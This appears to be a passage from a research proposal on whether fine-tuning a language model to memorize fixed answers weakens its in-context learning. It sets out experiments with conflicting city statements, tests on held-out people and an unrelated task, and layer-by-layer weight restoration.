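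If the statements in the fixed-city version always name the right city, the model can always answer correctly by copying, and competition would predict no loss of in-context learning. The statements could instead name the wrong city one time in ten, while the correct answer stays fixed. Copying would then be right 90% of the time, and memory could be right every time. The version with changing cities should have the same proportion of wrong statements, so that the two differ only in whether the answers can be memorized.

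The tests would cover the people from fine-tuning, people absent from the model's training data, and an unrelated classification task with arbitrary labels. Researchers should ask each conflict question in several formats, with and without the contradicting statement, and record the probabilities of the stated and memorized cities at several neighbouring checkpoints. More copies of the model could answer in full sentences instead of single names, to measure the effect of format while keeping the facts the same.

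In a network with dozens of layers, researchers could restore the original attention or feed-forward weights one block of layers at a time, rather than swap only the first layer, and see which restoration brings back the use of context. If restoring the feed-forward weights removes the memorized cities and the model uses its prompt again, memory was overriding an intact ability. If only restoring the attention weights helps, fine-tuning has changed how the model processes its context. Starting the same fine-tuning from earlier and later pretraining checkpoints would test whether long pretraining makes in-context learning more fragile, as Springer and colleagues' results suggest.

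The comparison between fixed and changing cities, both with mostly correct statements, would matter most. If only the fixed cities weaken in-context learning, and the loss extends to people outside the fine-tuning data and to the unrelated task, this would be the first general loss in a language model explained by competition with memory. If the loss affects only people in the fine-tuning data, the shared-cause view would hold for local loss, but failures like mT5's would still need a different explanation.
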